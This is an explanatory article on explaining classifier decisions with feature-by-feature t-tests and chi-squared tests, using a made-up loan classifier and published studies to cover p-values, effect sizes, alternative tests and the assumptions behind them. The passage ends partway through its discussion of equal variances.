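# Explaining a classifier's decisions with feature-by-feature statistical tests

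## What does it mean to explain a classifier by testing one feature at a time?

A classifier is a learned rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters, diagnostic models and credit-scoring systems are classifiers. Many are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output, so the field of explainable AI develops methods for making their decisions understandable. One of the simplest methods comes from introductory statistics. An analyst compares the classes on one measured property at a time, runs a significance test on each, and offers the properties that differ significantly as an explanation of the decisions.

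*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes a classifier as a function that maps an instance's feature values to a decision. An instance is one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant. A feature is a measured property of that case, either continuous (income) or categorical (type of employment).

A made-up loan classifier receives each applicant's income, age, education, type of housing and other features. Income is standardised, so zero is the average and +1 is one standard deviation above it. The classifier uses only income, approving applicants whose standardised income is above zero and refusing everyone else. Real classifiers are rarely this easy to describe, but here anyone can see the right explanation and compare a method's answer with it.

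Molnar's *Terminology* distinguishes the target, which the machine learns to predict, from the prediction, which is the model's estimate of the target. For a classifier, these are the true class and the predicted class. Suppose a lender once lent to everyone who applied, so its records show who repaid. If a low-income applicant repaid every instalment but the classifier puts her among the refusals, her true class is still "repaid".

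The analyst runs the classifier on a set of instances, preferably ones it was not trained on, and groups them by predicted class. She then tests whether each feature, considered alone, differs between the groups. For numeric features she uses a t-test to compare averages, and for categorical features she uses a chi-squared test to compare proportions. She reports the features with significant differences as what distinguishes approved applicants from refused ones.

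### What "significant" means

Every such test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim the analyst tests by measuring how poorly the data fit it. For a single feature and two classes, *Diagonal Discriminant Analysis with Feature Selection for High Dimensional Data* (2018) writes it as μ₁ = μ₂, meaning that the feature has the same mean in both classes. These are population means, and the analyst has only a sample, so the sample means will differ somewhat even if the null hypothesis is true.

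A test statistic, such as the t-statistic, measures the distance between the data and what the statistical model predicts. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were correct, including the null hypothesis. Suppose the approved applicants in a sample are on average three years older than the refused ones, and the t-test gives p = 0.02. If approved and refused applicants had the same average age in the population, and the other assumptions held, only two samples in a hundred would show a gap at least that large in either direction.

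A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true, because the p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value also does not show that the null hypothesis is the faulty assumption. Something else in the model may be wrong, which matters a good deal when a classifier has made the groups.

An analyst calls a result significant when the p-value is at or below a cut-off, the significance level, which she is supposed to fix before seeing the data. The usual cut-off is 0.05, mostly out of habit. Wasserstein and Lazar recount in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* that the statistician George Cobb told a forum of the American Statistical Association that colleges teach 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and that scientists and editors use it because they were taught it in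 college. The association's statement, approved in January 2016, warns against treating any cut-off as the border between true and false, and adds that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of a difference.

### Three comparisons that look alike

A table of features with a p-value beside each can come from quite different analyses. The thing to check is where the group labels came from. Suppose that the loan classifier's decisions on 1,000 past applicants turned out like this:

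| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 450 | 300 |
| Defaulted | 50 | 200 |

An analyst can compare the 750 applicants who repaid with the 250 who defaulted. This comparison uses the true classes and doesn't involve the classifier, so if education differs between the two groups, she has learned something about borrowers. Medical studies routinely report such comparisons, and text researchers use similar tests to learn about the texts themselves. *Towards Integration of Statistical Hypothesis Tests into Deep Neural Networks* (2019), for example, used chi-squared tests to find the words typical of each class of news story, and got "iraq", "minister" and "president" for world news.

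She can also compare the 500 approved applicants with the 500 refused ones. The classifier assigned these groups, so the differences between them describe its output. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, also group instances by the class the black box assigned, although they run no significance tests. They then look for feature values, and combinations of values, that are more frequent within one class than in the data as a whole. Testing one feature at a time is a cruder version of this. It can show that approved applicants are better educated than refused ones, but not that the classifier used education, and the loan classifier did not use it.

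The remaining comparison is between the classifier's errors and its correct decisions. Among the 750 people who repaid, the classifier was right about 450 and wrong about 300, and the analyst can test which features distinguish the wrongly refused from the rightly approved. She should compare only people in the same true class. If she pools everybody, the classifier made 350 errors and 650 correct decisions, and 86% of the people in the error group repaid, against 69% in the correct group. Any feature connected with repayment will then tend to differ between the two groups, whether or not it has anything to do with the errors. Staying within one true class removes this problem. With only two classes, it also makes comparing errors with correct decisions the same as comparing the two predicted classes among people with the same true outcome. Researchers now run tests of this kind on the internal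 features of language models too. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies a t-test to each of 24,576 internal features of GPT-2 Small, comparing the model's failures on a language task with its successes.

The comparisons are easiest to confuse when the classifier is accurate. If a classifier is right 99 times out of 100, its predicted classes are almost identical to the true ones, so the two tables of p-values will usually look much the same. The table for the predicted classes then mostly describes the data, and another equally accurate classifier would have produced nearly the same table, whichever features it relied on.

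### Ten "robust" features of breast tumours

A study of breast cancer diagnosis shows how a comparison of true classes can be mistaken for evidence about a model. In *Graph neural network-based breast cancer diagnosis using ultrasound images*, Chowa, Azam and colleagues (2023) used 647 ultrasound images of benign and malignant tumours. They computed ten features from the tumour region of each image. These features correspond to things radiologists look at, including circularity, solidity, brightness and several measures of texture. They then used a t-test to compare each feature between the benign and malignant images.

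All ten features were statistically significant by a wide margin. Circularity had a t-value of −35.06 and a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵¹. Even the weakest of the ten, a texture measure called correlation, had a t-value of 6.11 and a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Chowa and colleagues call this an analysis of "feature robustness" and conclude that the ten features form a robust set for classifying breast cancer accurately.

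The team tested the features before training the model. The model is a graph neural network in which each image is a node and images with similar feature values are linked. Its best version reached a test accuracy of 99.48%. The t-tests don't use any information from the network, so the t-values would have been the same if the team had trained a network that relied on circularity and ignored the other nine features, or one that used only texture. "Robust" is also an odd word for the result, since it normally describes something that holds up when conditions change, and the t-tests involved no such change.

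Other parts of the study test the model more directly, but not feature by feature. An ablation study removes or alters parts of a system to see what they contribute. The one here varies nine settings of the network and its training, such as the learning rate and the number of layers, but never removes a feature. Another experiment replaces all ten features with 6,084 generic shape descriptors taken from the whole image, and accuracy falls from 95.83% to 86.91% when the network keeps all links between images. The experiment doesn't show how much of that drop is due to losing circularity or any other single feature.

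The signs of the t-values may also conflict with what Chowa and colleagues expect. They expect malignant tumours to be less circular than benign ones and to have a higher "eclipse ratio", which compares the area of an ellipse drawn around the tumour with the area of the tumour. Both features have negative t-values, so if the team subtracted the means in the same order throughout, one of the two differences is in the opposite direction to the one they expected. A p-value of 10⁻⁸⁹ doesn't show whether a difference is in the expected direction.

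### Choosing features and explaining a model

The ultrasound team used its t-tests for feature selection, which means deciding before training which features a model should receive. This is a common use of the tests. For instance, *Systemic immune inflammation index guides machine learning for rapid TTP diagnosis* chose its features by clinical relevance and statistical significance, then built eight kinds of model on data from 196 patients with blood disorders.

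Statistical significance is a doubtful guide even for choosing features. *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research* points out that in small data sets, selecting by significance favours features whose association looks too strong by chance, and misses useful ones for lack of statistical power. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (Lo, Chernoff and colleagues, 2015) starts from the observation that researchers are finding more and more variables that correlate significantly with an outcome, but their predictions do not necessarily improve.

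*Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) describes post-hoc explanation methods as interpreting a trained model by identifying which features or samples influence its outputs. A t-test between true classes falls outside this definition because it needs no trained model. A t-test between predicted classes is a harder case. It is post hoc in the sense that it uses the trained model's outputs, but it measures whether a feature is associated with those outputs, while the definition requires influence.

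Measuring a feature's influence requires changing the model or its inputs. *Developing clinical prediction models* describes two ways to do this. One is to fit the model with and without the feature and measure how much performance drops. The other is permutation importance, which shuffles the feature's values among the instances and measures the drop in performance. Shuffling the loan applicants' ages leaves every decision unchanged, whereas shuffling their incomes changes many decisions.

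*Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (2026) takes a layer designed for selecting features and uses it to interpret networks after training. On one synthetic data set, the layer scored 0.906 for picking out informative features among its top 30, while other post-hoc methods scored between 0.96 and 0.99. This score reflects which features are informative in the data more than which ones the network uses, because a network may ignore an informative feature if a correlated one provides the same information.

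### Describing groups and explaining one decision

A refused applicant who asks for an explanation wants to know about her own case. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) observed in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* that most methods gave the most likely label for a new case but did not explain why the model had chosen it for that case. Per-feature tests do not explain this either, because they describe groups of cases.

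Testing for a difference between groups and predicting one person's group differ partly in direction. As *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* explains for brain scans, a t-test between groups concerns the probability of a feature given the group, while prediction for one person needs the probability of the group given the feature. Suppose that 300 of 500 approved loan applicants own their homes, compared with 250 of 500 refused applicants. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the difference is clearly significant. Yet someone who guessed "approved" for every owner and "refused" for everyone else would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than chance. And a homeowner whom the classifier refused because of her income learns nothing from the test result, since she resembles the approved group on home ownership.

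Studies that need both kinds of result can report them separately. *InertiaMPDD* (2026), a study on detecting depression from recordings, reports tests of differences between healthy and depressed people in one table and tests of predictive performance in another. It notes that a measure's average can differ between the groups even if the measure discriminates poorly between individuals.

To explain single decisions, researchers mostly use feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to one output. The best-known scores are Shapley values, an idea from game theory that the SHAP method applies to models. To calculate them, an analyst starts from the model's average output over all instances, reveals one instance's features in some order, and records how much the expected output changes with each feature. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes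 over all possible orders, and the values of all features add up to the difference between the instance's output and the average output. If the loan classifier outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal and approves half of all applicants, an approved applicant's income gets +0.5. Every other feature gets zero, at least in the version of the method that fills in the hidden features independently of the revealed ones. Analysts can also summarise the scores over many instances to describe the model as a whole. *An Explainable LSTM-Based Intrusion Detection System Optimized by Firefly Algorithm* uses SHAP to explain both single decisions and the whole model.

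### Why people use the tests anyway

A laptop can run several hundred per-feature tests in seconds. Exact Shapley values, by contrast, require a number of calculations that grows exponentially with the number of features, so most software approximates them.

Statistical tests are also familiar, especially in medicine. *Predictive models for clinical decision making* says that teachers and researchers in the field have long relied on the classical approach to statistics. A doctor who has never heard of SHAP has still read many tables of group comparisons. But people also bring their habitual misreadings to these tests. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that readers make fewer mistakes with estimates and confidence intervals than with significance tests, though they often misunderstand the intervals too.

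The best reason to use per-feature tests is probably that they need only a list of real instances and the decision made on each. SHAP and similar methods also require no knowledge of how the classifier works, but they have to run it on altered instances, and Moradi and Samwald object that randomly altered instances may resemble nothing in the real data. A journalist or a regulator with a spreadsheet of a bank's past decisions can run per-feature tests without the bank's help. They can also test features that the classifier never reads, such as the applicant's sex, if the spreadsheet records them. But the spreadsheet doesn't show what the bank would have decided if an applicant's income had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

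## How are the t-test and the chi-squared test run on a classifier's decisions?

Suppose the loan classifier has decided on 200 held-out applicants, whose records were not used to train it. It approved 100 and refused 100.

Before looking at any results, the analyst decides which features to test and sets the significance level, here 0.05. For each feature, she runs a t-test on the two groups' values or a chi-squared test on their category counts. She records the p-value together with the direction and size of the difference.

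Two features are enough to show the arithmetic: the number of years an applicant has lived at her current address, standardised in the same way as income, and whether she owns her home. The classifier uses neither feature, but both come out significant, for reasons a later section explains.

### Welch's t-test for numeric features

Approved applicants have a mean of 0.24 for years at address, and refused applicants have a mean of −0.24. The standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their mean, is 0.97 in both groups. So the means are 0.48 apart. The analyst needs to know how large a gap chance alone tends to produce in groups of this size. Welch's t-statistic divides the observed gap by an estimate of that:

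t = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

The subscript 1 stands for the approved applicants and 0 for the refused ones. In each group, x̄ is the feature's mean, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of applicants. The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the means, an estimate of how much that difference would vary from one pair of samples to the next. The standard error shrinks as the groups get larger.

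For years at address, each group contributes 0.97²/100, or about 0.0094, and the square root of the sum is 0.137. Dividing 0.48 by 0.137 gives a t of about 3.5. The sign depends on which group the analyst enters first, so swapping them would give −3.5.

To turn t into a p-value, she compares it with the t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal curve. How heavy they are depends on the degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the standard error. For Welch's test the formula is

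df = (s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₀²/n₀)²/(n₀ − 1)]

When the groups have the same size and the same standard deviation, the number of degrees of freedom is n₁ + n₀ − 2, which is 198 for the loan data. The p-value is the share of the t-distribution above 3.5 or below −3.5, about 0.0006.

The degrees of freedom fall when the groups are less alike. A worked example in *Independent Two-Sample Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics text, compares a group of 21 with a mean of 51.48 and a standard deviation of 11.01 to a group of 23 with a mean of 41.52 and a standard deviation of 17.15. The t statistic is 2.31. The formula gives about 38 degrees of freedom instead of 42, which makes the p-value slightly larger.

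Student's t-test is the older version. It assumes that the feature has the same variance (the square of the standard deviation) in both classes, and it pools the two groups to estimate that variance. With equally large groups the two versions give the same t, so the choice hardly matters for the loan data, but it can matter a lot elsewhere. The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library, compares 500 random values from a population with a standard deviation of 10 to 100 values from one with a standard deviation of 20. Student's test gives a p-value of 0.005 and Welch's test gives 0.064. SciPy runs Student's test unless the user sets equal_var to False, so an analyst who accepted the default would call this difference significant.

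Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test*, recommend Welch's test as the default. In their comparison, it controls false positives better than Student's test when the variances differ and performs almost as well when they are equal. They also advise against choosing between the two by first testing the variances. However, de Winter (2025), in the supplementary data for *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test*, reports that Welch's test gives too many false positives when a feature is skewed and the groups differ in size. The next section discusses this problem.

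The analyst should also report a confidence interval, which gives a range for the difference in means in the feature's units. For years at address, the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.75 years. If the test's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in 95% of samples.

### Pearson's chi-squared test for categorical features

Home ownership has no mean worth comparing, so the analyst counts:

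| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns home | 60 | 42 | 102 |
| Does not own home | 40 | 58 | 98 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The null hypothesis is that home ownership has nothing to do with the decision. To find the counts she would expect in that case, she multiplies each cell's row total by its column total and divides by the number of applicants. That gives 102 × 100/200 = 51 owners and 49 non-owners in each group. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the real counts are from the expected ones:

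χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

O is the observed count in a cell, E is the expected count, and Σ means summing over all cells. Squaring the differences keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling out. Dividing by E scales each squared difference relative to the expected count, since nine extra owners would be a large difference if she expected ten but a small one if she expected a thousand.

In the loan data, each observed count differs from its expected count by nine. The two cells for owners contribute 81/51 each and the two for non-owners contribute 81/49 each, so chi-squared is 6.48. The degrees of freedom are (r − 1)(c − 1), where r is the number of rows and c the number of columns, leaving out the totals. A table with two rows and two columns has one degree of freedom, because once the totals are known, any one cell determines the other three. With one degree of freedom, a chi-squared above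 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. The p-value for 6.48 is about 0.011.

SciPy gives different numbers for this test because it applies Yates' correction by default to tables with one degree of freedom, moving each observed count half a unit towards the expected one. This lowers the statistic to 5.78 and raises the p-value to 0.016. Both versions are valid, but a report should state which one it used.

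Chi-squared is never negative, so it doesn't show which group has more of a feature. The analyst has to look at the percentages to see that owners are more common among the approved. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) included this step in *Understanding Adults' Spatial Cognitive Processes*. They studied how 596 adults used an on-screen map in a numeracy test, and ran a chi-squared test on each short sequence of clicks, comparing people who found the right route with people who did not. For every sequence with a chi-squared value above 3.84, they checked which group used it proportionally more. The sequences that best separated the groups were around a left turn, where many of the unsuccessful people turned towards the left of the screen instead of the walker's left.

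When a feature has more than two categories, the chi-squared test doesn't show which categories differ, so the analyst also needs adjusted residuals. Suppose she records housing in more detail, and 60 of the approved applicants own, 30 rent and 10 live with family, while among the refused the numbers are 42, 38 and 20. Chi-squared is now 7.45 with two degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.024. An adjusted residual is the gap between a cell's observed and expected counts, divided by the gap's standard error. *Do important points change the game?*, a study of padel matches, treats values beyond ±1.96 as cells with more or fewer cases than expected. Among the approved, owning has a residual of 2.55, renting −1.19 and living with family −1.98, so the difference lies mainly with owners and people living with family.

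Raw chi-squared values are comparable only between tables with the same degrees of freedom and the same number of instances. *Review of feature selection approaches based on grouping of features* describes a higher chi-squared as a sign of greater dependence between feature and class, but ranking features this way can mislead when their tables differ in size. In the same example, the detailed housing feature has a higher chi-squared than plain home ownership (7.45 against 6.48) but also a larger p-value, because a table with more cells tends to produce a larger chi-squared by chance.

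### How large are the differences?

Neither t nor chi-squared measures the size of a difference, since both increase with the number of instances. With 400 applicants in each group instead of 100, and the same means and standard deviations, t would double to 7. For numeric features the usual effect size is Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s

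Here s is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. For years at address, d is 0.48/0.97, or about 0.49, so the average approved applicant is about half a standard deviation above the average refused one. Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who introduced the measure, suggested 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as rough marks for small, medium and large effects. If years at address follows a normal curve in each group, a randomly chosen approved applicant has been at her address longer than a randomly chosen refused one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ.

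When the standard deviations differ, pooling them makes less sense. Lakens (2015) recommends reporting a version of Hedges' g that does not pool them, in a later note on a blog post about Welch's test. Hedges' g corrects Cohen's d, which slightly overestimates the effect size in small samples. For the loan data, the correction changes only the third decimal place.

For categorical features, Cramér's V rescales chi-squared to run from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one):

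V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

In this formula, n is the total number of instances and k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Home ownership has V = √(6.48/200), or about 0.18. *DXSP*, a study of gestures in persuasive conversations, uses the conventional thresholds of 0.10 for a small effect, 0.30 for medium and 0.50 for large, which would make this effect small. The padel study calls values below 0.10 small and values from 0.10 to 0.30 low. Because labels vary, it is better to give the number.

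The labels "medium" for years at address and "small" for home ownership aren't directly comparable, because d and V are on different scales. For two equally large groups, a d of 0.49 corresponds to a correlation of 0.24 between the feature and the decision. In a table with two rows and two columns, V is the absolute value of that correlation. On this common scale, years at address has 0.24 and home ownership has 0.18, a much smaller difference than the labels suggest.

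### When another test fits better

The t-test compares means, which are sometimes a poor summary of the data. A few millionaires can pull up the average income of a group of ordinary earners, and ratings such as "poor", "fair" and "good" have an order but no fixed distance between them. In such cases the analyst can use the Mann–Whitney U test (also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test), which uses only the order of the values. It pairs every approved applicant with every refused one and counts the pairs in which the approved applicant has the higher value, with ties counting half. The loan data have 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs, so U should be near 5,000 if the null hypothesis is true. If years at address is normally distributed in both groups, U is about 6,370 and p is about 0.0008, close to the t-test's p-value.

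If outliers are the only worry, a trimmed t-test is another option. It cuts a fixed share of the values from each end of both lists and compares the means of what remains.

Suppose the refused applicants include many very young and many very old people, while the approved ones are mostly middle-aged. The mean ages could be identical, and a t-test would then show no difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the whole distributions. For every value x, it takes the share of each group at or below x, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Because it covers any kind of difference, it is less sensitive than the t-test to a plain shift in the mean. If years at address follows a normal curve in each group, the largest gap is about 0.20. In groups of 100, that gives a p-value of about 0.04, compared with 0.0006 for the t-test. When the groups differ in variance or the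 feature is skewed, De Winter suggests this test or the related Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the extremes.

Machine-learning researchers also apply such tests to a classifier's outputs to detect when new data no longer resemble the data it learned from. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran a classifier on both sets of data, then compared the predicted classes with a chi-squared test and the class probabilities with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. In the loan example, the analyst instead groups the data by the classifier's predictions and compares the features.

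The usual problem with categorical features is small counts. Chi-squared p-values are approximations, and SciPy's documentation includes a common guideline that every observed and expected count should be at least 5. Suppose 1 of the 100 approved applicants and 7 of the 100 refused ones have been bankrupt. The expected number of bankruptcies is 4 in each group, which is too low. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. It keeps the row and column totals fixed, calculates the probability of each possible table, and adds up the probabilities of those no more likely than the observed table. It gives a p-value of about 0.065 for bankruptcy, while the chi-squared test without Yates' correction gives 0.030, so whether the feature is significant at the 0.05 level depends on which test is used.

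Permutation tests work with almost any statistic. The analyst pools all 200 applicants, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and recalculates t. She repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled t is at least as far from zero as the original. For years at address, she should expect this about six times in 10,000. Using every possible split would make the test exact, but there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to split 200 applicants into two groups of 100, so in practice she uses a random sample of them. According to SciPy's documentation, a permutation test makes no strong assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but it can take a lot of computing and is not necessarily more accurate than the standard test.

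She can also adapt the shuffling to how the data were collected. In *DXSP*, each pair of speakers contributed three of the 138 moments, and moments from the same conversation are not independent. *DXSP* therefore shuffled the outcomes of whole conversations 10,000 times, keeping each set of three together, and recalculated chi-squared each time. A lender's analyst could do the same with people who applied more than once, provided the classifier gave each person the same decision every time.

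When a classifier has more than two classes, the analyst can compare their means with analysis of variance (ANOVA). There would be three means, for example, if a lender's classifier could also refer an applicant to a loan officer. ANOVA tests the null hypothesis that all the means are equal. Its statistic, F, divides the variation between the class means by the variation within the classes, and has k − 1 and N − k degrees of freedom for k classes and N instances. With two classes, F is the square of Student's t. A significant F shows that at least one class differs but not which, so the analyst then compares the classes in pairs. ANOVA also has a Welch version for unequal variances, which Delacre, Leys and colleagues (2020) recommend over the classic one. For categorical features, she can still use chi-squared, with another column in the table for each extra class.

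### Reading a table of results

Here are the two features from the loan example again, with income added:

| Feature | Approved | Refused | Test statistic | P-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, mean (SD) | 0.80 (0.60) | −0.80 (0.60) | t = 18.9 | < 0.001 | d = 2.67 |
| Years at address, mean (SD) | 0.24 (0.97) | −0.24 (0.97) | t = 3.5 | < 0.001 | d = 0.49 |
| Home ownership | 60% | 42% | χ² = 6.48 | 0.011 | V = 0.18 |

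A reader should first check that the columns are predicted classes, as they are here, and then read the group means and percentages for the direction of each difference. The effect sizes come next and the p-values last. Many journals write every small p-value as "< 0.001", so income and years at address look the same in that column, although the difference in income is more than five times as large.

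*Collaborative pedagogies in primary physical education* has a table with the same problem. It gives chi-squared results for questions about planning and teaching physical education, each based on 618 cases. Many rows have a p-value of .000, which means the software rounded a number below 0.0005, but Cramér's V ranges from .228 for keeping order in class to .564 for planning the content of lessons. Someone who read only the p-values would think the differences were equally strong.

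Very small samples can also make p-values look alike. *Differentiating Between Human-Written and AI-Generated Texts Using Automatically Extracted Linguistic Features* (Georgiou, 2024) used Wilcoxon rank-sum tests to compare five essays by English teachers with five by ChatGPT. The essays were grouped by who actually wrote them, so the results describe the essays and not a detector's decisions. For nouns, the statistic is 25 out of a possible 25, because every ChatGPT essay had a higher share of nouns than every human one. For auxiliary verbs, it is 0. Both have a p-value of 0.0122, and with five essays in each group the test can hardly produce a smaller one, however large the difference.

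The confidence intervals in Georgiou's table matter more than the p-values. Hedges' g for nouns is 2.56, but its interval runs from 0.78 to 4.33, so the true difference could be anywhere from large to extremely large. Adverbs have a p-value of 0.68 and a g of 0.17, but the interval runs from −1.15 to 1.49, which leaves room for a large difference in either direction. This row doesn't show that ChatGPT uses adverbs about as often as people do, because a result that isn't significant may only mean that the sample was too small.

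A results table also doesn't show how many features the analyst tested before choosing the rows, unless she adds a note. A few significant results out of three hundred tests mean much less than a few out of five. The table also doesn't show how the features are related. People who own their homes tend to move less often, so the rows for home ownership and years at address may partly reflect the same difference. Finally, the table doesn't show that income is the only feature the classifier uses.

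## What do the tests assume, and do classifier outputs satisfy it?

The p-values for income, years at address and home ownership can be trusted only if the data meet certain conditions. Both the t-test and the chi-squared test need independent instances. The t-test also needs group means that vary from sample to sample roughly along a normal curve, and Student's version needs equal variances. The chi-squared test needs expected counts that are not too small. A classifier can break any of these conditions. (It can also form the groups from the very feature under test, which the next section takes up.)

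### Independence

Instances are independent if the values of one give no information about the values of another, beyond what the population gives. Suppose a software error copies each of the 200 loan records once. The table for home ownership now has 120 owners and 80 non-owners among the approved, and 84 owners and 116 non-owners among the refused. The percentages and Cramér's V don't change, but chi-squared doubles from 6.48 to 12.96, and the p-value falls from 0.011 to about 0.0003. For years at address, t rises from 3.5 to nearly 5. Both test statistics rise because the formulas count each copy as a new applicant, even though the copies add no information.

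An analyst can find exact copies and delete them. Several records from the same person are harder to deal with, and much more common. A diagnostic classifier might receive five scans from each patient, and since the scans resemble one another, it will usually put all five in the same class. If each patient contributes m scans, and the correlation between two scans of the same patient is ρ for the feature being tested, then the variance of a group's mean is larger than the t-test assumes by a factor of

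1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five scans and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 500 scans are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. The t-statistic is too large by a factor of √3. A t of 2.5, with a p-value of about 0.01, should have been 1.4, with a p-value of about 0.15.

The simplest remedy is to average each patient's scans and test one row per patient. This works when the classifier gives all of a patient's scans the same class. Shuffling whole patients, the method *DXSP* used for its conversations, also works in that case. If a patient's scans fall into both classes, the ordinary test may even be too conservative, because it treats differences between patients as noise, which a comparison within each patient would remove. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (Al Kubaisi, 2026) used tests of this kind, which rank each speaker's samples against one another. Each of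 61 people with aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke, explained how to make a sandwich, described a series of pictures and retold the story of Cinderella. The groups being compared were the tasks, so every speaker appeared once in each. Predicted classes seldom divide each person's samples so evenly, and an analyst with an uneven mixture needs a regression model that gives each person a separate baseline.

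Repeated records can also compromise the held-out data. When Al Kubaisi trained a classifier to recognise the task, no speaker appeared in both the training and the test data, because a model trained on a speaker's data may recognise that person and seem more accurate than it is. The same precaution applies to patients' scans, since two of a patient's scans are not really held out if the other three were in the training data.

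### Words that come in bunches

Text breaks the independence assumption in a less obvious way. To compare how two classes of text use a word, analysts often pool each class's texts, count how often the word occurs in each pool, and run a chi-squared test on the counts. This treats every word as an independent observation. But words are bursty, meaning a text that uses a word once is likely to use it again. For example, a novel that mentions a character may mention her hundreds of times.

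Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, compare how often the name "Matilda" occurs in works by men and by women, using 409 works of British fiction. It occurs 408 times in the men's texts and 169 times in the women's, or 56.7 and 20.2 times per million words. The chi-squared test gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference. Yet all 408 occurrences in the men's texts are in a single text, and 155 of the 169 in the women's are in another. When Lijffijt and colleagues used Welch's t-test to compare the name's frequencies in individual texts between the two groups, the p-value was 0.44.

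To measure how common the problem is, they took the first 2,000 words of each text and split 400 texts at random into two groups of 200. They tested 3,302 words for a difference between the groups, and repeated this 500 times. Random groups do not truly differ, so a word's 500 p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the chi-squared test, 57.6% of the words failed this check, including very common words that appear throughout the collection. With tests that used one frequency per text (Welch's t-test, the rank-sum test and a bootstrap test, which resamples whole texts), between 3.6% and 4.8% failed, and these were rare words or words concentrated in a few texts. In another experiment, they shuffled individual words instead of whole texts, which breaks up the bunches. After that, the chi-squared p-values were not systematically too low for any word, so the bunching had caused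 the false positives.

A stricter significance level doesn't solve this, because the size of the error differs from word to word and the ranking of the words changes too. *Inadequacy of the chi-squared test to examine vocabulary differences between corpora* (2014) also used resampling and rejected both the original test and a modified version.

The false results can be persuasive. In the full texts, the chi-squared test finds that men use "back", "down", "out" and "up" significantly more often than women, and Lijffijt and colleagues remark that someone might take this for a discovery about men's interest in space. None of the four words was significant in the bootstrap test after correction for the number of words tested. An analyst could easily tell a similar story about a text classifier's decisions. She should calculate each word's frequency in each text and compare those frequencies.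 Even this is unreliable for rare words, since the t-test and the rank-sum test failed for nearly half of the words that occurred between 20 and 50 times.

### Normality

Suppose standardised income is normally distributed among all applicants, and the loan classifier approves those with a value above zero. Incomes in both the approved and refused groups then follow a half-normal distribution, which is highest at zero and falls away on one side only. Any classifier that applies a threshold to a normally distributed feature leaves it non-normal in both predicted classes.

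This does less harm than many textbooks suggest. As Lijffijt and colleagues point out, the t-test assumes that the difference between the means is normal, not that the individual values are. By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent values is approximately normal whatever the shape of their distribution, as long as its variance is finite. The number of values needed depends mainly on how lopsided the distribution is, which is measured by its skewness. A normal distribution has a skewness of 0, and a half-normal one has a skewness of about 1. Averaging n values divides the skewness by √n, so the mean income of 100 approved applicants has a skewness of only about 0.1. Features that the classifier doesn't use are affected even less. For example, a normal feature that has a correlation of 0.3 with income has a skewness below 0.01 within each predicted class.

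Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012), in *To test or not to test*, ran Student's t-test on two simulated groups of equal size, with between 10 and 50 values each. Both groups came from the same exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. At the 0.05 level, the test gave false positives between 4.5% and 4.8% of the time, close to the expected 5%. The equal group sizes helped because both means were skewed in the same direction by the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancelled the skew.

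Many classifiers produce very unequal groups. Suppose a fraud detector flags 20 of 1,000 transactions, and the analyst tests a feature that is exponentially distributed. The sample mean has a skewness of 0.45 for the flagged group and 0.06 for the rest, so little of the skew cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

Welch's test estimates the flagged group's variance from those 20 transactions alone. If they include none of the rare large values, their mean and standard deviation are both too low, and the small standard deviation makes the low mean look significant. This explains the false positives that de Winter reported for Welch's test. Most of them will make the flagged group seem to have lower values than the rest.

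The analyst can take logarithms of a feature such as transaction amount, which often removes most of the skew, or she can use a permutation test. If the feature has the same distribution in both classes, every way of dividing the 1,000 transactions into groups of 20 and 980 is equally likely, so the test is valid however skewed the feature is.

### Equal variances

The original loan classifier splits incomes in the middle, so both groups have a standard deviation of 0.60. If a stricter lender approved only the top 2% of incomes, the standard deviation would be about 0.33 in the approved group and 0.95 in the rejected group. An anomaly detector, which looks for unusual cases, tends to make the flagged group much more spread out than the rest, because it may flag extreme values at both ends.

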